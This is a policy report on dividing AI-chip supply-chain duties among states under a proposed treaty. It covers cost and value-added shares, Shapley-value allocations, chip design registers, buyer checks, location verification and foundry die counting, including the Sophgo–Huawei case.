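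Toolmakers' sales appear in chipmakers' capital spending. According to figures in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), TSMC, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix together invested $96.4 billion in 2025, nearly twice the roughly $52 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the components of all that year's AI chips. The industry association SEMI (2026) puts worldwide chipmaking equipment sales in 2025 at $135.1 billion. To find the part attributable to AI, an accountant would have to spread each machine's price over its working life and then over everything it makes, including the phone and computer chips that take up most advanced logic production.

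Component costs also leave out the designer's contribution. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80% on this chip, which implies a price of $32,000. That price is within the $30,000 to $40,000 range given by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000–$40,000*. The production cost of about $6,400 includes $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging and less than $960 for the logic dies. Nvidia keeps the remaining $25,600, out of which it pays for research and software. Its true margin is probably lower, because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems that likely have lower margins, according to Epoch AI.

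Value added takes account of this margin. *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from the American statistical agency NCSES, defines it as the value of output minus the cost of energy, materials and purchased services. The B200 figures, with the same split of memory between South Korea and Micron, would give the United States roughly 82% of the chip's price, South Korea 7% and Taiwan 6%. The rest goes on scrapped parts and auxiliary components. The Korean and Taiwanese figures are slightly too high, since SK hynix and TSMC also buy materials from others. The definition does not subtract the cost of machines, so what TSMC pays for them counts as its own value added, and the Netherlands again has no share in the chip.

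The supplier of an input can have a great deal of power even if the input is a small share of a chip's cost. Akimitsu explains this with the standard economic result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by θ%, where θ is the input's share of that cost. Doubling the price of HBM would add $2,900, or 45%, to the cost of a B200. Doubling the price of an input that accounts for a thousandth of the cost would add $6.40. But if that input were unavailable and had no substitute, the chip could not be made.

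### Market concentration

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu reports scores of about 10,000 for EUV lithography machines, 8,100 for advanced packaging, 4,174 for HBM and 2,030 for design software. The packaging score is the square of TSMC's 90% share, and the HBM score comes from the three makers' shares in late 2025 (57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174).

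These scores treat each company as a separate supplier, but a treaty binds states. With Counterpoint Research's shares for the second quarter of 2026, the HBM score falls to 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913, so the market looks less concentrated than before. Counting the two Korean firms as a single supplier, the score *rises* over the same period, from 6,682 to 7,213. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Which Korean firm leads matters little to a treaty, but inspectors could check declared output against the records Bernstein used, which are export statistics for the Korean provinces where the two companies make HBM.

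The index is reliable only if the market is defined correctly. Design software scores lowest of the four because the three largest firms have 74% of the whole market, yet every advanced chip depends on them. A high score can mislead too. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and the market scores 9,804. A treaty that assigned duties by concentration would therefore rank China alongside the Netherlands. But gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, and China leads because it built the refineries. Other states could build their own, probably sooner than anyone could copy an EUV machine.

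The scores are also a poor basis for dividing a duty. Dividing it in proportion to the three highest scores would give 45% to lithography, 36% to packaging and 19% to HBM, roughly the reverse of their shares of component cost. Adding a fourth market would change all three percentages, even though no state's contribution had changed.

Averaging a state's market shares across steps is no better, because a surplus of software cannot make up for a shortage of factories. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives the United States 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and related intellectual property, 47% of manufacturing equipment, 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging, which average 36%.

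### Borrowing a method from carbon accounting

People who divide responsibility for carbon emissions along a supply chain face a similar problem, because several companies cause the same emissions. One of their tools is the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds to the result, taken over every order in which the participants could join.

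*Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for carbon emissions between power stations and electricity users, on the ground that demand ultimately drives generation. The method calculates the emissions that every possible group of participants would cause, then how much each member adds. Thirty participants can form over a billion groups, so a large network needs shortcuts. Five states can form only 32 groups, including the empty one, so a negotiator can check the whole calculation by hand.

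Applying the formula requires first deciding who is responsible for what. *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains* (Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, 2018) applies it to a chain of companies under three principles. Each company is responsible for its own emissions only, for its own and those of the companies that supply it, or for its own and those of the companies further down the chain that it supplies. In each case the Shapley value divides the emissions of a step equally among the companies responsible for them. In the paper's example of a carton of milk, the producer of animal feed causes 21% of the emissions. It bears 21% if companies are responsible only for themselves, under 4% if they are also responsible for their suppliers, and 55% if they are also responsible for their customers. The retailer's shares under the same three principles are 7%, 23% and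 1%.

The harm from AI chips occurs at the end of the supply chain, when somebody trains or runs a dangerous model. If companies answered only for their own step, or for their own suppliers, the model's developer would bear all the responsibility and the chip suppliers none. Supplier states bear a share only under the principle that suppliers answer for what happens further down the chain, which is the accounting equivalent of enabler responsibility. A government that rejects enabler responsibility has no reason to accept a share based on it, even if the share is carefully calculated.

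The Shapley value suits a regulator who does not know what it costs each company to prevent pollution. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* finds that, among all schemes whose shares add up to the actual emissions, the Shapley value minimizes the largest possible departure from the socially best level of pollution. A treaty body would be in much the same position as that regulator, since TSMC and SK hynix have little reason to reveal what compliance costs them.

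### A worked example with five states

The following example, created for this report, has five participants that together make 100% of present output: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If any of the first four leaves, output is zero. If South Korea leaves, Micron still makes a fifth of the HBM, so the other four can make 20% of the chips. The United States counts as indispensable because of its software and factory tools, even though buyers could replace its chip designs. Treating Japan as indispensable is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because some of its machines have rivals.

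The five states can join in 120 different orders. In the 24 orders where South Korea comes last, the other four can already make 20% of the chips, so South Korea adds 80%. In the other 96 orders it adds nothing, because some indispensable state is still missing. Its average contribution is 24 × 80% ÷ 120 = 16%.

Taiwan also comes last in 24 orders, where it adds 100% because the other four can make nothing without it. In six more orders, Taiwan comes fourth and South Korea last, and Taiwan adds the 20% that the four can make without Korean memory. Its average is (24 × 100% + 6 × 20%) ÷ 120 = 21%. The same calculation gives 21% each to the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the five shares add up to 100%.

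Splitting the chips into two groups gives the same result more quickly. A fifth of the chips need only four states, so those four share the credit for them equally. The other four-fifths need all five states, so all five share the credit equally.

- South Korea: 0.8/5 = 16%
- Each of the others: 0.2/4 + 0.8/5 = 5% + 16% = 21%

Micron's share of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026 was closer to 18%. With that figure, South Korea's share becomes 0.82/5 = 16.4%, and the others have 0.18/4 + 0.82/5 = 20.9% each. If Micron could supply half of the HBM, South Korea's share would fall to 10% and the others would rise to 22.5% each.

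Now suppose American foundries can also replace a tenth of Taiwan's output, in packaging as well as logic. Without Taiwan and South Korea, the other three states have logic for a tenth of the chips and memory for a fifth, so they can make a tenth. With Taiwan but not South Korea, the group can still make a fifth. The first tenth of output therefore needs three states, the next tenth needs Taiwan as well, and the remaining four-fifths needs all five.

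- South Korea: 0.8/5 = 16%
- Taiwan: 0.1/4 + 0.8/5 = 2.5% + 16% = 18.5%
- The United States, the Netherlands and Japan: 0.1/3 + 0.1/4 + 0.8/5 = 3.3% + 2.5% + 16%, or about 21.8% each

Taiwan's share falls because the other states can partly do without Taiwan. The new plants are American, but they need Dutch and Japanese machines, so the Netherlands and Japan take on as much of the difference as the United States does.

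### How much depends on the set-up

The arithmetic is exact, but the shares depend on how the participants are chosen. In the first version of the example, adding Germany as a sixth state, because it supplies mirrors and lasers, lowers South Korea's share to 13.3% and the others' to 17.3% each. Germany and the Netherlands would then bear 34.7% between them, but only 21% if they joined as a single European party. Ciardiello and colleagues found that, in supply chains where companies answer for their customers, a firm that splits in two likewise bears more in total than it did as one. Under a treaty, neighbouring states would therefore have a reason to merge their memberships, and the other states would have a reason to object because their own shares would rise.

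The length of the period matters as much. Over a single year, installed machines would keep running, at least if they needed no parts or servicing from their makers. The Netherlands and Japan would then add nothing, leaving three states in the calculation. South Korea's share would be 0.8/3, or 26.7%, and Taiwan and the United States would each have 0.2/2 + 0.8/3, or 36.7%. A treaty meant to allow an emergency halt would therefore depend on different states from one meant to restrain the industry for a decade.

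The formula is also a choice. *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* (Gopalakrishnan, Granot and Granot, 2021) uses another rule from cooperative game theory, the nucleolus. This rule makes the smallest surplus that any possible group gets, beyond what it could produce alone, as large as possible. In the first version of the example, it gives every state 20%, and Micron's output would not reduce South Korea's share until Micron could supply more than 60% of the HBM. The Shapley value seems the better choice for a treaty because it adjusts the shares as each partial substitute appears. South Korea would find it hard to accept a rule that did not reduce its share when a competitor had a fifth of the market.

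### Why the measures disagree

The table compares the results. The first two columns rest on Epoch AI's estimates and give South Korea four-fifths of the memory.

| State | Component cost, late 2025 | Price of a B200 | Shapley value, with Micron's fifth | Shapley value, with American foundries too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 82% | 21% | 21.8% |
| Taiwan | 28% | 6% | 21% | 18.5% |
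| South Korea | 50% | 7% | 16% | 16% |
| Netherlands | 0% | 0% | 21% | 21.8% |
| Japan | 0% | 0% | 21% | 21.8% |
| Not assigned | 10% | 5% | none | none |

South Korea has the largest share by component cost and the smallest by the Shapley value, and both results are correct. HBM is expensive and a chip needs a lot of it, but another country also has a supplier. The Netherlands is the reverse case, because its machines never appear on the bill for a chip but nobody else can make them. The United States accounts for most of the price because Nvidia can charge five times what the chip costs to produce. That share is a guide to how much the country could pay, but says very little about what would happen if it refused.

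The Shapley value also has weaknesses. It counts Taiwan once, although Taiwan supplies both logic and packaging and could stop production by withholding either. It ignores what a state would lose by refusing to supply its part. It also depends on guesses about what groups of states could produce without the others. Nobody has observed this, and governments will be tempted to skew the guesses in their favor. South Korea, for example, would gain by exaggerating how fast Micron could expand. Component costs are uncertain too, but auditors can check them against invoices.

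They have also begun to matter in existing policy. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, American licensing rules for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China require evidence that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's method can test this by converting the number of exported chips into the amounts of HBM, packaging and logic wafers used to make them. The licensing rules are an export control and do not divide duties among states, but a treaty's registry could use the same conversion.

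These shares are meant to add up to 100%, which is right for a budget but can be wrong for a duty to prevent harm. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* studies emissions that several companies can each help to reduce. It finds that the companies make the best effort only if the emissions attributed to them add up to more than the actual total. Suppose an extra inspection at Taiwan's packaging plants would cost $40 million and prevent a diversion of chips that would do $100 million of damage. If Taiwan were liable for 21% of the damage, the inspection would save it only $21 million, so it would lose money by inspecting. If it were liable for all of the damage, the inspection would save it $100 million. The same reasoning applies to South Korea if it could have prevented the diversion by tracking its memory. A treaty could charge Taiwan 21% of the inspectorate's budget and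 still make Taiwan and South Korea each liable for the full damage.

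## Duties for the United States: chip design and design software

American chip designers are involved both before and after a chip is made. Long before a foundry starts production, they decide how fast the chip will calculate, how much memory it will have and how quickly it can exchange data with other chips. Once the chips are packaged, the same companies sell them or install them in their own data centres, and they continue to write the software the chips need. No other firms in the supply chain know as much about both the chips and their buyers, and the US government is best placed to make the designers share that knowledge.

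The software includes firmware, the low-level program that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Designers sign it cryptographically so that a chip will run only versions they have approved. An update can add some functions to chips already in use, though an owner can decline it or keep the chip offline. Designers know much less about what happens after the first sale, when a buyer may resell the chips or rent them out. A treaty should therefore ask designers for what they know or can change: the specification, the first buyer, the firmware and any security features in the hardware.

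### A register of chip designs

The United States could require its companies to register every chip design above a performance threshold before sending it to a foundry. American export rules already contain a suitable measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The main threshold in the export rules is 4,800, though they also cover some weaker chips.

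Companies design chips to stay below regulatory thresholds. The American controls of October 2022 depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. The United States changed the test a year later. A treaty register should therefore start well below the level at which restrictions begin. If designers had to register every chip scoring above 2,400, inspectors would learn of a chip designed to score 4,700 before anyone manufactured it. The designer could keep the layout secret and file only its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the layout.

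The closest measure in force is a list of approved chip designers. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, introduced extra checks for advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)). Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under the AI chip controls, and one way to overcome the presumption is to show that the designer has American approval. To join the list, designers apply to the bureau, and a government committee decides (Federal Register (2026)). A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrowed the ways chips from unlisted designers can escape the presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

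A treaty could build on this list, but the list would have to record designs as well as companies, and other parties would need access to it. Drafters will find few examples to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposed AI agreements into categories. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but none of the categories covers registering designs or controlling design software.

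### Checking buyers

Buyer checks matter because of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Lawmakers are concerned about intermediaries in Southeast Asia and about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips.

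*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that neoclouds, cloud firms that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power, must now list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before they receive chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre is late. Buyers accept this while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with demand, a neocloud that disliked the questions could buy from a designer that asked fewer. A treaty should therefore require every designer to make the same checks and to tell the others about the orders it refuses.

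A chip designer can check some orders with simple arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts of power with roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. If a company orders 20,000 such chips for a building with a 5-megawatt connection, it can't run them all there, and the designer should ask where the chips are going.

The November 2026 rule sets a numerical limit on rented computing power. A data centre abroad needs an American licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal, and those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. The limit equals the capacity of about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. A treaty could use a similar limit, but it would have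 to specify which users are forbidden without relying on one country's list of adversaries.

### How a chip could prove its location

A server at a known place can locate a chip by the delay in its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server checks the signature and the delay. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

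Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 400 kilometres of cable away. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take over 40 milliseconds. An inspector can narrow the area further by using servers in several cities.

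A quick answer proves that the key is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because busy networks also cause delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). At the speed of light in fibre, that corresponds to a timing error of only a third of a millisecond. The method could easily tell Singapore from mainland China, but might not tell it from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

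Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software is a basic version of location tracking. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it has not said when the requirement will start. The software combines communication delays with operating data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, using Epoch AI's data.

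A smuggler will not install this software, so it cannot find most stolen or resold chips directly, but it can show that a declared buyer no longer has them. Suppose a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and only 9,400 respond from the right area. The other 600 may be broken, switched off or in another country, and inspectors would know which building to visit and how many chips to ask to see.

Even a perfect answer would not show who is using the chip or for what purpose. Some methods would also be easier for an owner to cheat than others.

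| Method | What it can establish | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips | Which chips are in the building that day | Move them between visits, unless cameras stay behind |
| The owner signs a declaration | Who is liable if it is false | Lie |
| Software measures the delay | Roughly where the responding machine is | Tamper with the software, or answer from another machine |
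| A secured chip signs the answer | Roughly where that chip is | Extract its secret key |

The American Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would accept inspections, company declarations or location signals as ways to track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its own software has since weakened the association's objection, at least for rough checks on owners who cooperate. The software has not shown whether the method would work against a government that wanted to cheat.

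### Use checks and the wait for secure hardware

Designers could also build chips that make some forbidden uses difficult. Scher and Thiergart think limits on data transfer are especially promising. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but very slow ones to anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it would be nearly useless in a large training run spread over many groups, which must constantly exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would still need access to the building, because an owner could otherwise add faster cables.

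A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory or restrict which other chips the AI chip connects to, and a protective enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers who took on the work could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) still gave hardware-enabled location tracking its lowest grade for readiness, meaning that the technology lacked even working prototypes. The paper gave its highest grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and to periodic inspections of data centres.

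If development began when a treaty was signed in January 2027, secure hardware might be ready in early 2029 on the optimistic estimate, or in 2032 on the five-year estimate that the MIRI draft cites. If chips last five years and nobody refits the old ones, the last unsecured chips would retire between 2034 and 2037. The first version of the American duty should therefore rely on sales records, inspections and delay measurements, and set a date after which every newly registered design must include the secure hardware.

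Other parties would also need to know that the United States had built what it promised. An American agency could ask a designer for a secret way around the mechanism, or for special chips without it. Barnett and colleagues also give their lowest grade to the task of verifying that new chips contain the right mechanisms. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random, open them and compare them with the registered design, but this destroys the chips, and a small hidden change would be hard to spot among billions of transistors.

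In August 2025, Nvidia publicly argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could use them, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. This is a serious objection to a secret shutdown command. Foreign buyers also have reason to object to such a command, because the US government might use it in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. The objection is weaker against a published function that only signs location checks. Any extra function can contain a flaw, but using a stolen key to misreport a chip's location would do less harm than using one to switch off a hospital's or a bank's computers. A treaty could begin with location checks alone and send the results to an international body instead of to Nvidia or the US government.

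### American chip-sale rules in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, though it is close. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval that congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but both chambers must still vote on this one and the president must sign it.

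The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department write rules for tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad, or for monitoring buyers' stocks of them. It would not cover chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a treaty partner could hardly accept it, because the country with the leading AI companies would monitor other countries' chips but not its own. The same is true of Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds.

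Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The remaining bill concerns chipmaking equipment.

For now, licensing policy is looser than it was in 2025. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on such exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American users, and require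 the Chinese recipients to screen out unauthorised remote users. Faisal reports that Nvidia has nevertheless stopped selling licensed H200s, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

Within a year, the American government opened a market, put conditions on it, restricted access through rental and came close to a statutory ban on the next generation of chips. A 25% payment also gives the government a financial interest in granting licences. A treaty that requires the United States to refuse certain buyers should also forbid such payments, or at least send the money to the common inspectorate.

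### The design software halt of 2025

Every advanced chip design depends on software from the same three suppliers, so design software is more widely needed than any one company's chip. The United States already had a narrow control on this software. Since August 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send to China any software made for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer structure that most AI chips of 2025 did not use.

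In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to supply chip design software to customers in China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, suspended its financial forecasts and stopped sales and services in China. On 2 July, just under five weeks later, the department withdrew the requirement, and the three companies began restoring access.

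The United States lifted its curbs on design software as part of a trade bargain with China. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve export applications for controlled goods, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. It lifted curbs on ethane and aircraft engine parts at about the same time as those on design software.

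The episode showed that Washington could stop all three suppliers within days, including Siemens EDA, which has a German parent. At least for this duty, a treaty could treat Siemens EDA as an American supplier if Germany agreed not to help it move the work elsewhere.

It is much less clear whether the halt would have stopped anyone from designing AI chips. An advanced chip usually takes more than a year to design, and a team that loses updates and technical support for five weeks can often keep working with the software it has installed. But Synopsys told investors in September that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China, so the effects on its business outlasted the halt. Some of that disruption probably came from customers who no longer trusted the supply. They had good reason to pay for Chinese alternatives, and each halt that ends in a bargain gives them more reason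 and more time to do so.

The United States gained something by lifting the restriction, so the halt worked as a trade measure, but it would have failed as a safety duty because a government could have regained unrestricted software by offering something Washington wanted more. A treaty should therefore take the decision out of bilateral trade talks. For example, the United States could promise to keep its licensing requirement until a majority of the other supplier states agreed to relax it. The same clause should protect customers in countries that comply. Otherwise, South Korea could open its memory plants to inspectors and still lose its design software in a dispute over car tariffs.

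Licences should also be specific, because most users of the software design chips for phones, cars and household appliances. A treaty could exempt them and require suppliers to check customers who use the most advanced manufacturing processes, confirm that any design above the threshold is on the register, and stop support if it is not. Suppliers might not see a design that a customer keeps on its own computers, so they would need the foundry to confirm what the customer finally submitted.

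### How large the American share should be

There is a strong case that the United States should bear the largest share of the costs. Nvidia keeps about four-fifths of a B200's price before research and other expenses, so the US government could tax design profits heavily and its companies would still earn more per chip than their suppliers. US influence also extends well beyond design. Foreign foundries and packaging companies already consult a US list of approved designers, and the foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

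The opposing argument is that design is easier to replace than the other steps, even for companies less rich than Google and Amazon. Huawei designs AI chips in China despite years of American sanctions. Engineers can change employers, and a finished design, unlike an EUV machine, is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. If Nvidia refused to sell to a determined buyer, that buyer could hire its own designers and perhaps get a worse chip a few years later.

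This is a good reason not to rely on American designers to stop production, but a weaker reason to drop the duties to register, check and pay. A replacement design would still have to go to a foundry, where it would stand out because it was not on the register. As long as American companies sell most AI chips, their records also cover most of the buyers that inspectors care about. The United States should therefore do the largest share of the reporting and pay the largest share of the costs, while the treaty relies on fabrication and packaging for an emergency halt.

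The United States also supplies factory tools, made by Applied Materials and Lam Research, and HBM, made by Micron. These companies need the same duties as their foreign competitors, whatever the United States does about design. If South Korea's memory makers had to refuse orders from an undeclared factory and Micron did not, the factory would order from Micron.

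## Duties for Taiwan: fabrication and packaging

A foundry already keeps records of its output for business reasons. It tracks every wafer through hundreds of steps, bills customers for the wafers and tests the dies before anyone pays to package them. Taiwan's main duty under a treaty would be to make TSMC share some of these records and let inspectors check them.

No other company in the supply chain could provide such a complete count. Memory makers know how many stacks they sold, but not how many ended up in working chips. A designer that wants to hide will report nothing, but it still has to send its design to a foundry, and only a handful of plants can make the leading AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning in January 2025, when it gave reporting duties to foundries because there are few of them and they can help verify the many designers and packaging companies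 they work with.

A count taken at packaging would show how many AI chips exist, because that is the step at which a die receives its high-bandwidth memory. A count of dies alone would not be enough, since most advanced dies go into phones and computers.

### A count in five steps

The count would follow an order through TSMC.

1. The designer submits its layout, and TSMC checks that the design is on the treaty's register. TSMC then makes the masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer. Nobody can print the design without them, so inspectors could keep the masks under seal between declared production runs.
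2. TSMC finds out who owns the designer, who will package the dies and who will receive the finished chips. It starts no wafers until it has answers.
3. TSMC starts the wafers. They travel through the plant in closed carriers that hold 25 each, and the factory's software logs every movement. Inspectors can count carriers without learning what happens inside the machines.
4. TSMC tests the dies and records on a map of each wafer which ones work. It can also burn an identity number into each die.
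5. The packaging plant records which dies and memory stacks go into each package, tests the result, gives it a serial number and reports who bought it.

The total at each step should agree with the total at the step before. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second is roughly the number of dies lost at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a large die of 800 square millimetres, this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. The table follows an invented order for a chip with two such dies and eight memory stacks.

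| Stage | Count | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 400 full carriers |
| Wafers finished | 9,800 | The 200 scrapped wafers |
| Dies on finished wafers | 627,200 | 64 on each wafer |
| Dies that pass testing (70%) | 439,040 | Wafer maps and the 188,160 rejects |
| Packages assembled | 219,520 | The 1,756,160 memory stacks they used |
| Packages shipped (95%) | 208,544 | Serial numbers and the 10,976 failures |

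Inspectors would have to follow batches of dies instead of comparing quarterly totals. Epoch AI estimates that about eight weeks pass between making a die and packaging it, so a plant that was expanding quickly would always seem to have lost some dies, even if it had diverted none.

### Where the count can fail

Yield is the easiest figure to falsify. Suppose 75% of the dies in the example worked but the plant reported 70%. It could then hide 31,360 good dies among the rejects, enough for 15,680 chips. Inspectors should therefore have TSMC keep rejected dies until someone witnesses their destruction. If the good dies were still in the bin, one reject in six would work, and a random test of 30 rejects would find no working die only about once in 240 tries. If the good dies had already been removed, the bin would be 31,360 dies short, unless somebody had added other scrap. The MIRI draft by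 Scher and colleagues would count a broken finished chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and the same rule should apply to dies.

TSMC has little reason to give dies away. A customer that buys whole wafers and has another company test and package them has more opportunity to cheat, because TSMC never learns how many of the dies work. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a version of this in which a customer orders a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then pays a separate packaging company to build it into a product above the legal limit. The foundry counts the dies accurately, but nobody counts the finished AI chip. A treaty could close this gap by forbidding TSMC to release dies from a registered design, or from any design large enough to be suspicious, except to a packaging plant that inspectors also monitor.

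Staff could also run wafers that never enter the official log. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors confirm a plant's real capacity, install cameras, audit its inventory and interview employees. If the plant's own management is hiding production, interviews are probably the most useful of these measures, because many people would have to keep the secret. Even a perfect count in Taiwan would miss production at TSMC's plants in other states and at China's SMIC.

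### The Sophgo dies

TSMC has already lost track of a very large number of dies. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip.

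Checking Sophgo's name against a list would not have helped. Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Huawei was on an American restricted list and Sophgo was not. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost a million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 2.9 million dies, from wafers costing about $500 million, or roughly $170 a die, in an article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. Checking TSMC's shipping records could presumably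 settle the question quickly, which is a good argument for a register that people outside the company can read.

Huawei still had the dies it had received before the shipments stopped. Its next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two 910B dies, so the stock was enough for between 1 million and 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed. In October 2025, a year after TSMC cut Sophgo off, TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The processors also contained older-generation memory from Samsung and SK hynix. A buyer that can store both dies and memory can keep assembling chips long after suppliers stop selling.

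TSMC might have caught the order earlier by looking at the design. Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. A register of digital fingerprints would have missed the resemblance because it catches only exact copies. TSMC would have had to compare the two layouts, but the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts can prohibit foundries from analysing a customer's design files. Taiwan should make such terms unenforceable for chips above the treaty's threshold, at least for automated comparisons that no employee sees.

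Tracking the dies to the packaging plant would have been even simpler. If TSMC had been required to match every die to a finished package, Sophgo would have had to show where its first few thousand dies had gone before it could order the next million.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

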